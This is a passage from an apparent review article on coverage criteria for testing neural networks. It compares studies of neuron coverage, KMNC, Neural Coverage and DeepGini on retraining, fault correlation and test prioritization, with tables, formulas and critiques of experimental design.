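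Gradient-based retraining did not help more against the first version, contrary to what the earlier explanation predicts. The two versions were also about equally good at finding errors (p = 0.45), so rotation and blur cannot explain why DeepHunter found fewer errors than PGD. Yang and colleagues conclude that coverage-guided and gradient-based methods uncover different defects even when they use the same kind of change.

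That conclusion may be too strong, because the "same kind of change" covers very different images. Raising the brightness moves all the pixels in one direction, while PGD moves each pixel separately. DeepHunter's default setting also allows larger changes, of up to 51 of 255 brightness levels for most of an image's pixels, compared with 16 for the gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and 8 on SVHN. Gradient-based training may have failed only because it never prepared the networks for changes so large or so uniform. Coverage may have played no part in the difference. Both versions of DeepHunter used it, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect.

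The replication also reports that both kinds of retraining reduce accuracy on ordinary images (p = 0.002), and that the earlier tables show the same effect. They do for PGD retraining, but they also show that coverage-guided retraining raised accuracy on ordinary images for all three SVHN networks.

### Detecting people in crowds

Pavlitskaya and colleagues ran a similar test on a different task, detecting people in photographs. Their network, YOLOv3, draws a box around each person. They trained it on about 10,000 images of crowded scenes from the CrowdHuman dataset and reserved 5,000 for finding errors. Since a detector can be partly right, they scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which rises when the network finds people and falls when it draws false boxes. They counted an altered image as a bug if the network's score on it fell to 60% or less of its score on the original, or to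 30% or less under a stricter setting.

For some networks, they also required the altered image to have higher coverage than the original, measured by NC, NBC, SNAC, or NBC and SNAC combined. They made one set of bugs with natural changes, such as flipping, cropping or altering the brightness, and another with Daedalus, an attack that makes a detector output many false boxes. They retrained 20 networks, 16 with the coverage condition and four without. The table shows the average improvement over the original network. For corrupted images, it uses a related score averaged over many kinds of corruption.

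| Retraining images | Tested on | With coverage condition | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | Ordinary images | 26.29% | 25.93% |
| Natural changes | Adversarial images | 60.25% | 63.46% |
| Natural changes | Corrupted images | 36.71% | 39.34% |
| Adversarial changes | Ordinary images | 26.35% | 27.16% |
| Adversarial changes | Adversarial images | 63.50% | 67.19% |
| Adversarial changes | Corrupted images | 35.93% | 36.38% |

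Retraining improved the networks in every case, but the coverage condition brought no further improvement. Networks retrained without the condition did slightly better on average, but the difference is probably noise, because it is much smaller than the gap between two networks retrained without the condition on natural changes, which improved by 58.34% and 68.58% on adversarial images. The condition may also have left fewer images for retraining, since it rejected some bugs that the simpler definition would have accepted.

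Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested a rather unusual form of coverage. They compared each altered image only with its own original, so an image could qualify by activating neurons that hundreds of others had already activated. A criterion for the whole suite would reject such an image. Their result is evidence against preferring images with high individual coverage, but it is less informative about building a suite whose images together cover many neurons.

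The size of the improvement also calls for some caution, because the researchers added both the altered images and their originals to the training data. The originals came from the 5,000 reserved photographs, which the first network had never seen. New photographs of crowds would probably help a detector even unaltered, which may explain why the score on ordinary images rose by about a quarter in every case. A comparison with a network retrained on only the original photographs would have shown how much the altered images contributed.

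Unlike the SVHN classifiers, these networks became more robust to kinds of change absent from their retraining data. Retraining on images with natural changes helped against Daedalus almost as much as retraining on Daedalus images did. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) found that classifiers retrained on attacks aimed at the concepts behind a prediction also did better on unseen PGD examples, although training on PGD itself worked best. How well robustness carries over appears to depend on the task and the images, so it can't be judged from one dataset.

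### What retraining can and cannot show

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *RobOT* that retraining is the only way to judge a test for a neural network, because a misclassified image is useful only if training on it improves the network, whereas a bug in a program can be fixed directly. They built a test generator guided by the loss and compared it with ADAPT, a coverage-guided generator, over equal running times. ADAPT produced more misclassified images, but retraining on them raised accuracy under attack by 24.79% on average, compared with 39.67% for the loss-guided images. The number of errors a test suite finds can therefore be a poor guide to how much the suite will improve a network.

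However, the evaluation favored the loss-guided generator because Wang and colleagues measured robustness with FGSM and PGD, which also use the loss to perturb images. In another experiment, they retrained networks on gradient attacks and tested them on images from three coverage-guided generators. Measured robustness was 18.64% to 26.41% lower than against gradient attacks. The choice of test images can therefore affect which suite looks better after retraining.

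*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) describes a more careful design. It divides the test images in two, selects retraining images from one part and evaluates the network on the other. It compares each selection method with random selection of the same number of images, and repeats everything 100 times to allow for chance in training. It also replaces adversarial examples with blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images. Adversarial examples would put coverage at an unfair disadvantage against methods that select images by uncertainty, because many attacks stop as soon as a wrong label scores slightly higher than the right one, which leaves the network with low confidence and makes the image easy for those methods to find.

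A baseline without coverage guidance matters because retraining can work very well without showing that coverage helps. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) tested seven criteria and three ways of choosing which images to alter, on four datasets. Retraining on the failing images raised accuracy on other altered images by 61.51 to 86.78 percentage points and lowered it on the original test sets by an average of only 0.37 points. The gains were similar for all seven criteria, although the fastest needed about two hours per search and KMNC needed more than two days. All 84 combinations used a coverage criterion, so they do not show how well the same alterations would have worked without one. The simplest explanation for the similar gains is that the altered images, with fog, rain and blur, produced most of the improvement.

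Test suites are also used to estimate how often a network will fail before anyone relies on it, and retraining doesn't measure how well a suite does this. A thousand photographs from an unfamiliar city might expose a serious weakness in a driving network but be too few to correct it. VGG-16's accuracy fell to 10% after training on DeepHunter's images, which shows that the images were bad training material for that network under that procedure, though they could still have been good tests.

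## Why would coverage fail to track faults?

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why code coverage helps testers find bugs. Inputs that run the same part of a program tend to succeed or fail together, so one test can stand in for many. Rare errors can also be in parts that no test has run, so a suite that reaches more parts is more complete. Researchers have proposed several reasons why this logic might fail for neural networks, but have tested few of them. Dong and colleagues offer two of these reasons to explain their own results, but advise treating them with caution until someone examines them properly. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, still lists the relation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge.

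### A few inputs may cover nearly everything

The simplest explanation is saturation. Suppose each neuron passes its threshold on 5% of inputs, independently from one input to the next. The chance that a neuron is still uncovered after m inputs is 0.95^m, so the expected coverage is

NC = 1 - 0.95^m

If each input has an independent 5% chance of activating any given neuron, expected coverage is 40% after 10 inputs, 72% after 25 and 99.4% after 100. Another thousand inputs could reveal many errors but could raise expected coverage by at most 0.6 percentage points.

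Real neurons differ in how often they fire. If half of them pass the threshold on 9.9% of inputs and the other half on 0.1%, the average is still 5%, but 100 inputs cover only 55% of the neurons and 1,000 inputs cover 82%. Coverage therefore rises quickly at first and then levels off well below 100%. Yan and colleagues saw a similar curve for five coverage criteria as they added adversarial examples to a test suite.

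Some networks reach full or nearly full neuron coverage with very few images. *TensorFuzz* (2018) cites an experiment in which 25 random MNIST images covered close to 100% of a digit classifier's neurons. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) reached 100% on LeNet-1 with only two images, at a threshold of 0, and then found many more wrong outputs. Full neuron coverage therefore doesn't show that testing is complete. The two images were probably unusual, though, because ten random images covered an average of 30.5% of the neurons across LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. If those ten had fully covered LeNet-1, the average would have been at least 33%.

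Saturation also depends on the threshold. In the study by Harel-Canada and colleagues, 100 unaltered images covered an average of 86% of neurons across eight networks at a threshold of 0, but only 1.2% at 0.75. If saturation were the main problem, coverage should predict errors better at the higher threshold, where the score has plenty of room to rise. Coverage did not predict errors better at 0.75, where its average correlations with attack success were close to zero.

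*TensorFuzz* makes the same criticism of NBC, that a few examples can achieve full coverage, and Dong and colleagues repeat it. The results of Ma and colleagues do not support this claim, since NBC on LeNet-4 was only 16.2% even with the whole MNIST test set plus the JSMA examples.

A saturated score barely varies between suites, so its correlation with errors should be close to zero or impossible to calculate. Saturation may explain some of the null results at low thresholds, but it cannot explain why some correlations were strongly negative when suites were the same size.

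### Right and wrong outputs may share the same cells

Each criterion divides a network's activity into cells. For neuron coverage, a cell is one neuron being above its threshold, and for KMNC it is one section of a neuron's range. Covering a cell once is informative only if the inputs in it mostly succeed or fail together. If the network instead gets 2% of the inputs in every cell wrong, a suite of 1,000 inputs will contain about 20 errors whether it reaches 100 cells or 900. For coverage to predict errors among suites of the same size, the cells that only high-coverage suites reach must have higher error rates than the rest.

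Li, Cao and colleagues express a similar idea with the law of total variance. Let H be 1 if the network is right about an input and 0 if it is wrong, and let Z be the cell that the input falls in. Then

Var(H) = E[Var(H | Z)] + Var(E[H | Z])

The first term is the variance within cells, and the second is the variance between the cells' average accuracies. For a network that is 90% accurate, with two equally common cells, the total variance is 0.09. If accuracy is 90% in both cells, all of the variance is within cells, and knowing an input's cell doesn't help predict whether the network will classify it correctly. If accuracy is 100% in one cell and 80% in the other, the variance between cells is 0.01, which is only a ninth of the total despite the large difference in accuracy.

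Two earlier results favor this explanation. Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout the cells, and Yan and colleagues found that gradient attacks still succeeded under a limit on how much they could change coverage. Neither result shows where errors on unaltered images lie.

Misclassified natural inputs may pose a different problem. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) summarizes Li and colleagues' argument that these inputs are scattered sparsely over the cells, which makes them hard to find by filling cells. Pavlitskaya and colleagues report the related suggestion that the criteria are too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural errors.

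If shared cells are the problem, coverage should work better when error rates differ between cells. Results for surprise coverage fit this prediction, since its likelihood version did poorly on networks such as ResNet-50, where adversarial and natural inputs had similar surprise values.

*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) is another favorable case. It scores neurons by how likely they are to be involved in failures, selects the highest-scoring ones in each layer, and counts how many of these a set of synthetic images activates. Failures were more common when the images activated more of the selected neurons. The relation is partly built in by how the neurons are selected, but it shows that a count of active neurons can track errors if the neurons are chosen for that purpose.

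Activations can also be useful without any such selection. Li, Cao and colleagues divided the range of each neuron in the last hidden layer into equal sections, much as KMNC does. They then chose a small sample of images whose spread over the sections matched that of a large unlabeled collection, rather than trying to reach as many sections as possible. This sample estimated the network's accuracy on the whole collection as precisely as a random sample about twice the size. The sections must therefore carry some information about errors. KMNC may lose much of it because it records only whether any input has reached a section, not how many have.

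### Would finer criteria help?

A finer criterion, which divides each neuron's range into more sections, should help if coverage fails because the cells fill up too quickly. If coverage fails because right and wrong outputs occur in the same cells, a finer criterion will help only if its smaller cells separate the two.

The evidence favors the shared-cells explanation. Junjie Chen and colleagues found that KMNC was far from saturated on ResNet-20, yet in their study it almost never had even a moderate positive correlation with the share of adversarial inputs. SNAC did better, but this may be because it counts activations outside the training range, not because it divides that range more finely.

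Smaller cells also have a drawback, which Li, Cao and colleagues describe in the context of sampling. The more precisely a variable accounts for a network's errors, the more finely divided it has to be, and the harder it is for a small sample to represent. In the extreme case, every input has its own cell, so coverage equals the number of inputs and all suites of the same size get the same score. TKNP came close to this in Yan and colleagues' experiments.

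Shared cells do not fully explain the results either, because many of KMNC's correlations at a fixed suite size were strongly negative. If error rates were equal in all cells, those correlations should be near zero. They can be negative only if the inputs that cause errors fall into fewer different cells than other inputs do, as Ming Yan and colleagues suggested for KMNC. The cells then differ in error rate, but a tester who prefers high coverage will tend to avoid the errors.

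### Activation is a matter of degree

A program either runs a statement or does not, and a statement it does not run has no effect on the result. A neuron's activation is continuous. At a threshold of 0.5, an activation of 0.51 covers a neuron and 0.49 does not, although the next layer receives almost the same number. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) points out that a neuron at 0.4 counts as uncovered but still influences the output. Yan and colleagues argue that running a new statement suggests that a test has exercised new functionality, whereas activating a new neuron may not.

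A network can also change its answer without any neuron crossing a threshold. Suppose 1,000 neurons feed into a logit with weights of 0.1, and an attack raises each activation by 0.01. The logit rises by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1, which may be enough to change the label. Gradient attacks are good at finding small changes that add up this way.

If this explanation is right, errors will occur without new coverage, new coverage will often bring no new behavior, and scores will depend on an arbitrary threshold. The findings fit the first and third predictions, since attacks succeed without much new coverage and scores at different thresholds often correlate poorly. But shared cells would also allow attacks to succeed without new coverage, and no experiment has distinguished between the two explanations.

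Yuan and colleagues trained three networks with the same two-neuron layer, one to classify handwritten digits and two to generate them. The two neurons' activations formed different patterns depending on the task, even where their ranges were the same, so a criterion based on ranges could miss the difference. The researchers did not count errors, so the demonstration shows that thresholds and ranges discard information, but not that this information would help find faults.

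In ordinary software too, inputs to the same statement can succeed or fail, just as inputs to the same cell can. For example, a statement that divides one number by another works for every divisor except zero, so running it once does not prove that it is correct. Code coverage may work better because such mixed results are less common in programs, but none of these studies measured how common they are in programs or in classifiers.

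### Neurons act together

*DeepXplore* bases its case for neuron coverage partly on the idea that each neuron extracts a specific feature of the input. Harel-Canada and colleagues object that many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Their example, taken from earlier research on visualizing what activates neurons, is a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A picture of a cat would cover this neuron without testing its response to cars. They add that neurons in deeper layers are more likely to represent one distinct feature, so the objection may apply less there.

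Even if every neuron had a single meaning, counting neurons separately would ignore how they combine. If each neuron is either on or off, the 52 neurons of LeNet-1 have 2^52 possible patterns, or about 4.5 quadrillion. Two inputs can cover all 52 neurons if each activates the ones the other leaves off, but they produce only two of these patterns. Most patterns may never occur in practice, so a tester could not aim to cover them all.

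The finer criteria that examine each neuron separately have the same weakness. Two neurons may always rise together on one test suite and always move in opposite directions on another, yet each may have the same range in both suites. KMNC could then give the suites identical scores even though the network behaved quite differently. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with the cloud of activations for the digit 7, which could rotate 90 degrees without changing the scores.

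Sekhon and Fleming proposed a compromise between counting single neurons and counting whole patterns. Their criterion takes groups of three neurons, two from one layer and one from the next, and checks whether the test inputs produce every on-off combination for each pair within the group. LeNet-5 has 651,720 such groups. The table gives average coverage over the three LeNets, with a threshold of 0.

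| Test inputs | Neuron coverage | Coverage of three-neuron groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 random images | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| 550 images from a guided search | 98.5% | 31% |

The new criterion is harder to satisfy. On LeNet-1 the 550 images scored only about 11.6%, because most of them activated every neuron and so produced the same pattern. Of these images, 483 caused what Sekhon and Fleming call corner-case behavior, and they cite this 87.8% rate in the criterion's favor. But they identified such behavior by checking whether networks disagreed, a method they admit gives some wrong verdicts. They also did not compare test suites with high and low scores on the new criterion, so the rate may only reflect an effective search.

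If ignoring combinations of neurons were the main problem, criteria that include them should track errors better. The little evidence available suggests they don't. Sign-Sign coverage, which considers neurons in adjacent layers, did no better than simpler criteria in Junjie Chen and colleagues' small test. TKNP records whole patterns, but its score mostly reflects the number of images tested. But both criteria reduce activations to signs or ranks, so their failure does not rule out a better measure of how neurons act together.

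### One image can satisfy two detectors

A neuron counts as covered if any test image activates it, whatever else that image contains. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a driving network with one neuron that detects vehicles and another that detects stop signs. A single picture of a car and a stop sign covers both neurons. The network might still fail on a car without a sign, or a sign without a car, but a tester who relied on the coverage score would have no reason to check those cases.

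Ordinary programs have this problem too. Suppose a program brakes if it detects a car and, in a separate check, stops if it detects a sign. A test with both objects runs every statement. Adding a test with neither covers every outcome of both decisions, but the two cases with only one object remain untested. Only path coverage would require testing all four combinations. Taking the union therefore cannot by itself explain why coverage would work for programs but not for networks, though it may be a bigger problem in a network, where far more units combine to produce each output.

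If the argument is right, a search for high coverage will favor images that activate many neurons at once. The altered images in Harel-Canada and colleagues' study may well have done so, but that would be weak evidence for the argument, because their attack explicitly evened out the activations within each image. Nobody has compared test suites that have equal coverage but differ in whether they include the separate cases.

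*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* notes that activating one neuron may deactivate others, so a search can fail to activate all its target neurons with one image. Full coverage would then require several different images, which would preserve some variety in the test set.

### Features the network never learned

Neurons respond only to what a network has learned to detect, so a test suite could cover all of them and still miss something important. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that high coverage may just mean that the test images share the biases of the training images. They mention a network that recognizes ships by the water around them. Ordinary photographs of ships at sea could activate all the neurons involved, but a photograph of a ship in a dry dock might expose the error. The tester could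 not learn from coverage that such a photograph was missing, because the network has no neuron for the shape of a hull.

Code coverage has a similar limitation, since no test can execute a check that the programmer forgot to write. Goldman and Tsotsos did not test their argument, and the adversarial examples in most of the studies could not test it because they are small alterations of familiar pictures. A test would need photographs taken in conditions absent from the training data.

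### Distorted images raise coverage

Large or unnatural changes to an image can produce unusual activations whether or not they reveal an error that matters. The effect should be strongest for NBC and SNAC, which count only activations outside the range seen in training. Yan and colleagues compare heavily altered images to program inputs that break the program's stated requirements. Failing on such an input does not necessarily mean the program is faulty, and the same is true of a classifier that fails on an unrecognizable picture.

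The results partly fit this explanation. On ResNet-20, SNAC tracked crude FGSM changes better than subtle CW ones. Harel-Canada and colleagues' images usually became less natural as coverage rose, though λ may have caused both changes.

However, distortion is a poor explanation for a missing correlation between coverage and the number of errors. Heavy distortion makes networks fail, so it should make coverage and errors rise together. But distortion can explain why a high error count may be a poor predictor of how the network will perform in use.

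KMNC may be an exception. It counts only sections inside the training range, so an image that pushes many activations outside that range adds little to the score. A suite of such images could cause many errors and still have low KMNC. This may contribute to the negative correlations, but the studies did not report how many activations fell outside the range, so they did not test this explanation.

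### Some classes activate more neurons

A search for higher coverage may also drift toward classes that activate many neurons. *NCCR* (2025), which proposes a measure of robustness, found that images of the same digit produce very similar activations in LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. It concludes that different classes should have different coverage, and that blindly raising coverage is unreasonable. The most direct test of this explanation is the experiment in which many altered digits became 8s, though it had no control.

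In Harel-Canada and colleagues' main experiment, most correlations between coverage and the evenness of predictions were positive. If drift were common, most should have been negative, so drift seems to depend on the network and the attack. It also applies only when someone alters images to raise coverage, so it cannot explain the weak results for randomly drawn suites.

Yuan and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that inputs from a single class could saturate neuron coverage. In their two-neuron example, images of the digit 1 alone would activate both neurons. Such saturation seems less likely in full-size classifiers, since Ming Yan and colleagues found that neuron coverage kept rising as they added classes to test suites of the same size.

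## Do later activation measures predict faults better?

Yuan and colleagues designed Neural Coverage (NLC) to avoid the weaknesses they saw in earlier criteria. It measures how widely the activations in each layer vary and how strongly they vary together, instead of counting covered neurons. In their experiments, a search guided by NLC found far more errors than random alteration. A 2026 review accepts the design of that experiment but questions the rest of the evaluation and whether NLC is a coverage criterion. Other researchers tested whether coverage can identify likely errors in a pool of unlabeled images and found that the network's uncertainty does this much better.

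### How Neural Coverage works

Yuan and colleagues begin with eight requirements for a coverage criterion. It should treat activations as continuous values, capture correlations between neurons, reflect how a layer's activations are distributed, and respond to how densely they cluster. It should also be able to use the training data, run as fast matrix operations, update with little computation for each new input, and need no settings from the tester. By their assessment, none of twelve earlier criteria meets all eight.

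For two neurons i and j in the same layer, the covariance cov(i, j) is the average, over the test suite, of the product of their deviations from their mean activations. It is positive if the neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer l of m neurons,

NLC(T, l) = (Σ over all i and j in layer l of |cov(i, j)|) / m²

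and the score for the network is the sum over its layers:

NLC(T) = Σ over layers l of NLC(T, l)

If a layer has two neurons with variances of 4 and 9 and a covariance of 3, its score is (4 + 9 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 4.75.

The absolute value in this formula discards the sign of the covariance, which is part of what the criterion was supposed to capture. A covariance of -3 would also give 4.75, so NLC does not distinguish neurons that rise together from neurons that move in opposite directions. Yuan and colleagues had used a 90-degree rotation of the digit 7's activations as an example against earlier criteria. For a suite of 7s alone, that rotation would not change NLC either, because it only swaps the two variances and reverses the sign of the covariance.

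The formula also gives a test suite a higher score when neurons are correlated. If two neurons each have a variance of 1, the suite scores 0.5 when they vary independently and 1 when their activations are always equal, although equal activations produce fewer combinations.

### A coverage score that can fall

Jinhan Kim and colleagues argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a coverage score should never fall when a tester adds inputs, because new tests cannot undo what earlier ones exercised. Kim and co-author Shin Yoo had helped invent surprise coverage, a competitor of NLC, but readers can check their objection to NLC with arithmetic. If a neuron's activations on two inputs are +10 and -10, their variance is 100. Adding two inputs with activations of +5 and -5 reduces the variance to 62.5.

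Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem and made NLC ignore any input that would lower the score. The score then depends on the order of the inputs. If +10 and -10 come first, the score reaches 100, and +5 and -5 have no effect. If +5 and -5 come first, the score reaches 25, and +10 and -10 then raise it to 62.5.

Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling the test images 20 times for each of three networks on two datasets. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. A difference this large could reverse a close comparison between two test suites, but it could not explain the largest differences that Yuan and colleagues reported, some of which were more than fiftyfold.

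NLC also has no upper limit, so a tester cannot express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues accept this and advise developers to raise the score as high as they can.

Adding up the layers also lets one layer dominate the total. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of it for every network and dataset. This may be the layer that produces the logits, since the ImageNet version of each network has 990 more counted neurons than the CIFAR-10 version, which is exactly the difference between 1,000 classes and ten. If it is, NLC mostly measures how widely the network's class scores vary, rather than its internal activity. Kim and colleagues suggest reporting each layer separately.

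They also propose replacing the sum of absolute covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the activations occupy. They give two matrices as an example:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suite, neuron 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| First suite, neuron 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| First suite, neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second suite, neuron 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
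| Second suite, neuron 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Second suite, neuron 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The entries of each matrix add up to 16, so NLC is the same for both, but the determinants are 56 and 48. The determinant also penalizes correlation, which NLC rewards. But it is zero whenever a neuron's output never changes or a suite has no more inputs than the layer has neurons, which would make it useless for many real layers without some adjustment. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the determinant is slower to compute and does not resolve their more basic objections.

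### Which suites ought to score higher?

Yuan and colleagues evaluated NLC partly by deciding in advance how a good criterion should rank certain test suites. In one experiment, they compared the ordinary test images with two sets of noisy copies of only 100 of them, one as large as the test set and the other ten times as large. They reasoned that the real images were the most diverse, followed by the larger set of copies. The table shows how much each suite added to the coverage of the training data for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10.

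| Criterion | 10,000 test images | 10,000 noisy copies | 100,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC (threshold 0.75) | 2.15% | 2.52% | 4.54% |
| KMNC (k = 100) | 8.52% | 26.96% | 28.37% |
| TKNC (k = 10) | 0.38% | 0.36% | 0.68% |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

NLC ranked the suites in the expected order for all three image classifiers on both datasets, and for a text classifier. Most of the other criteria gave the highest score to the largest suite. The first two columns are more informative because they compare suites of equal size. The copies of 100 images scored slightly higher on neuron coverage than 10,000 different images did, and three times as high on KMNC.

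Kim and colleagues object that diversity depends on the measure. Using histograms of neuron activations, they found that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images differed very little from the full test set. The difference was about 200 times greater when all 100 images came from a single cluster of similar ones. With another measure, 40 well-chosen images represented the whole test set. These results show that the assumed order need not hold, but they may also reflect how coarse the two measures are. Most testers would probably still consider 10,000 different photographs more varied than noisy copies of 100.

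Yuan and colleagues' second assumption was that adversarial examples, which induce errors, would score higher than ordinary test images. On ResNet50, NLC was 1.0 for the test images, 2.4 for CW examples and 22.9 for PGD examples, while neuron coverage fell from 2.15% for the test images to 0.90% for CW and 1.43% for PGD. The adversarial sets were about five times as large as the test set because they were made from the training images. But PGD examples made from the test images still scored 8.6 on NLC, so size alone does not explain the PGD result.

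NBC, SNAC and distance-based surprise coverage also gave adversarial examples higher scores. To check whether the scores rose because of errors or just because of the altered pixels, Yuan and colleagues applied the same attacks to 1,000 test images but kept the changes too weak to alter the network's predictions. They expected these harmless images to score above zero but below the full test set of 10,000. Only NLC's scores fell in that range for both attacks on all three networks.

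This is weaker evidence that NLC detects errors than it looks, because the harmless set was only a tenth the size of the test set. Increasing the number of noisy copies tenfold raised NLC about ninefold, so the harmless set might have scored lower just because it was smaller. Comparing 1,000 successful attacks with 1,000 unsuccessful ones would have been a better test.

Kim and colleagues also doubt that the harmless images are weak tests, because the alterations move them closer to the boundary between classes. They compared such images with ordinary ones on 101 mutants, which are networks with planted faults that imitate developers' mistakes. The altered images exposed 46 mutants and the ordinary ones exposed 44. This difference is tiny, but it is enough reason to question the assumption that the altered images must be less useful.

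Kim and colleagues argue more broadly that coverage and the power to reveal faults are different properties, so a suite full of edge cases need not score highly. On that view, some of the poor correlations in earlier studies would not count against coverage. But they also write that the main purpose of a coverage criterion is to make a suite good enough to detect most faults. If so, coverage must be related to faults in some way, even if a suite with more errors does not always score higher. They recommend building a sequence of suites, each containing the previous one, and checking how the coverage score changes as the suites expose more real or planted faults.

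### Using the score to guide a search

Yuan and colleagues also used NLC to decide which altered images to keep when searching for errors. Kim and colleagues call this study "a straightforward and properly-designed contribution", and accept that NLC can be useful for generating tests even if it cannot be used to tell when testing is complete.

The search started with 1,000 test images and changed their contrast, brightness or texture, or moved, scaled, rotated or blurred them. It kept an altered image if the change was not too large and the coverage score rose. It ended after 10,000 iterations or six hours. The table shows how many of the kept images ResNet50 misclassified.

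| Guidance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| NC | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| KMNC | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 |
| TKNP | 5,983 of 9,380 | 7,190 of 10,000 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 73 of 93 | 7,246 of 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

The search guided by NLC found 84% more errors than the unguided search on CIFAR-10 and 55% more on ImageNet. Its errors were also more varied, with wrong predictions in 732 ImageNet classes compared with 595. Its images were more natural according to the Inception Score and FID.

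The unguided search skipped both the coverage check and the limit on the size of the change, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage. TKNP is a better baseline because, at the setting used here, it counts practically every ImageNet image as new, so its search is almost the same as an unguided one with the size limit. NLC still found 2,785 more errors than TKNP. This is some of the best evidence that an activation measure can guide a search toward errors, although it comes from one network design.

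The count may be inflated, because the search can keep altering an image after the network has misclassified it, and the new versions will often fail for the same reason. DeepHunter, which sets failing images aside, still found tens of thousands of errors with KMNC. The search here kept no images when it used KMNC, so a criterion's success seems to depend heavily on the search that uses it.

Other researchers have tried giving more weight to neurons that matter for the network's decision. *NPC* reports that one such criterion distinguishes between test suites of equal size that contain different numbers of natural errors.

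### Putting the likely errors first

Labeling images is expensive, so testers often want to start with the ones that the network probably got wrong. Researchers call this test prioritization. Two common methods use coverage. The "total" method sorts images by how much each one covers on its own. The "additional" method repeatedly picks the image that adds the most coverage to those already chosen. The additional method is relevant to whether images selected for coverage reveal more errors than an equal number of random ones, a question that the studies of random suites left open.

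Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed ignoring the inside of the network and using only its output probabilities. If p(c) is the probability that the network gives to class c, the score of an image x is

DeepGini(x) = 1 - Σ over classes c of p(c)²

The score is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the network's probabilities would differ. An image with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 scores 0.34, and one with 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 scores 0.64, so a tester would label the second image first.

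The usual measure of success is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If n images include k errors, and o(i) is the position of the i-th error in the ordering, then

APFD = 1 - (Σ over i of o(i)) / (k · n) + 1 / (2n)

With ten images and two errors, the APFD is 0.85 if the errors are first and third, and 0.15 if they are eighth and tenth. A random order averages 0.5. The highest possible value depends on how many of the images are errors, and is only 0.75 if half are. Feng and colleagues therefore rescale the APFD so that a perfect ordering gets 1.

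On MNIST with LeNet-5, DeepGini scored 0.984. Surprise coverage scored 0.658, the best result among the coverage metrics. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 scored 0.38, which is worse than random. KMNC scored 0.599 but took more than nine hours, while DeepGini took less than half a second.

Some of these coverage results may be artifacts. TKNC reached its maximum after at most 86 of the 10,000 images. Each image on its own has the same TKNC, so the order of the rest was arbitrary and the APFD should have been close to 0.5. It was 0.023, which means nearly all the errors came last. The most likely explanation is that the program left tied images in some fixed order.

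### A replication with a hundred networks per task

For *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella wrote their own comparison code without consulting the original code. They tested 39 orderings on three image datasets and one collection of film reviews. The table gives the average APFD in percent, on ordinary images and on a mixture of ordinary and corrupted ones. "Top probability" puts the images with the lowest top probability first.

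| Ordering | MNIST | MNIST, mixed | Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, mixed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC (0.75), additional | 43.8 | 48.7 | 42.5 | 45.8 | 48.9 | 46.7 |
| TKNC, additional | 49.8 | 56.0 | 50.5 | 53.7 | 50.1 | 50.6 |
| SNAC, total | 51.3 | 70.4 | 49.7 | 59.6 | 50.3 | 49.9 |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5 | 69.7 | 76.7 | 71.5 | 61.2 | 57.9 |
| DeepGini | 98.2 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 72.4 | 70.9 | 68.9 |
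| Top probability | 98.2 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 72.3 | 70.8 | 68.8 |

On ordinary images, none of the coverage orderings in the table was much better than random. TKNC scored almost exactly 50%, which supports the suspicion that its earlier score of 0.023 was an artifact. SNAC did better on two of the mixed sets, perhaps because it picks out distorted images, which the network gets wrong more often. DeepGini outperformed both coverage and surprise but was not significantly better than top probability.

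Turning surprise into a coverage measure can waste useful information that activations contain about errors. When Weiss and Tonella sorted ordinary MNIST images by their distance-based surprise, the APFD was 92.5%. When they divided the same values into sections and chose images to cover as many sections as possible, it was about 65%.

Sorting the film reviews by total neuron coverage, highest first, produced an APFD of 26.5%, far worse than random. Reversing an ordering changes its APFD from A to 1 - A, so putting the reviews with the lowest coverage first would have scored 73.5%, the same as DeepGini. Neuron coverage was therefore highly informative for this network, but its proponents had expected high coverage to predict faults, and here low coverage did. Coverage was much less informative on the image datasets, so a tester could not rely on reversing the rule for every network.

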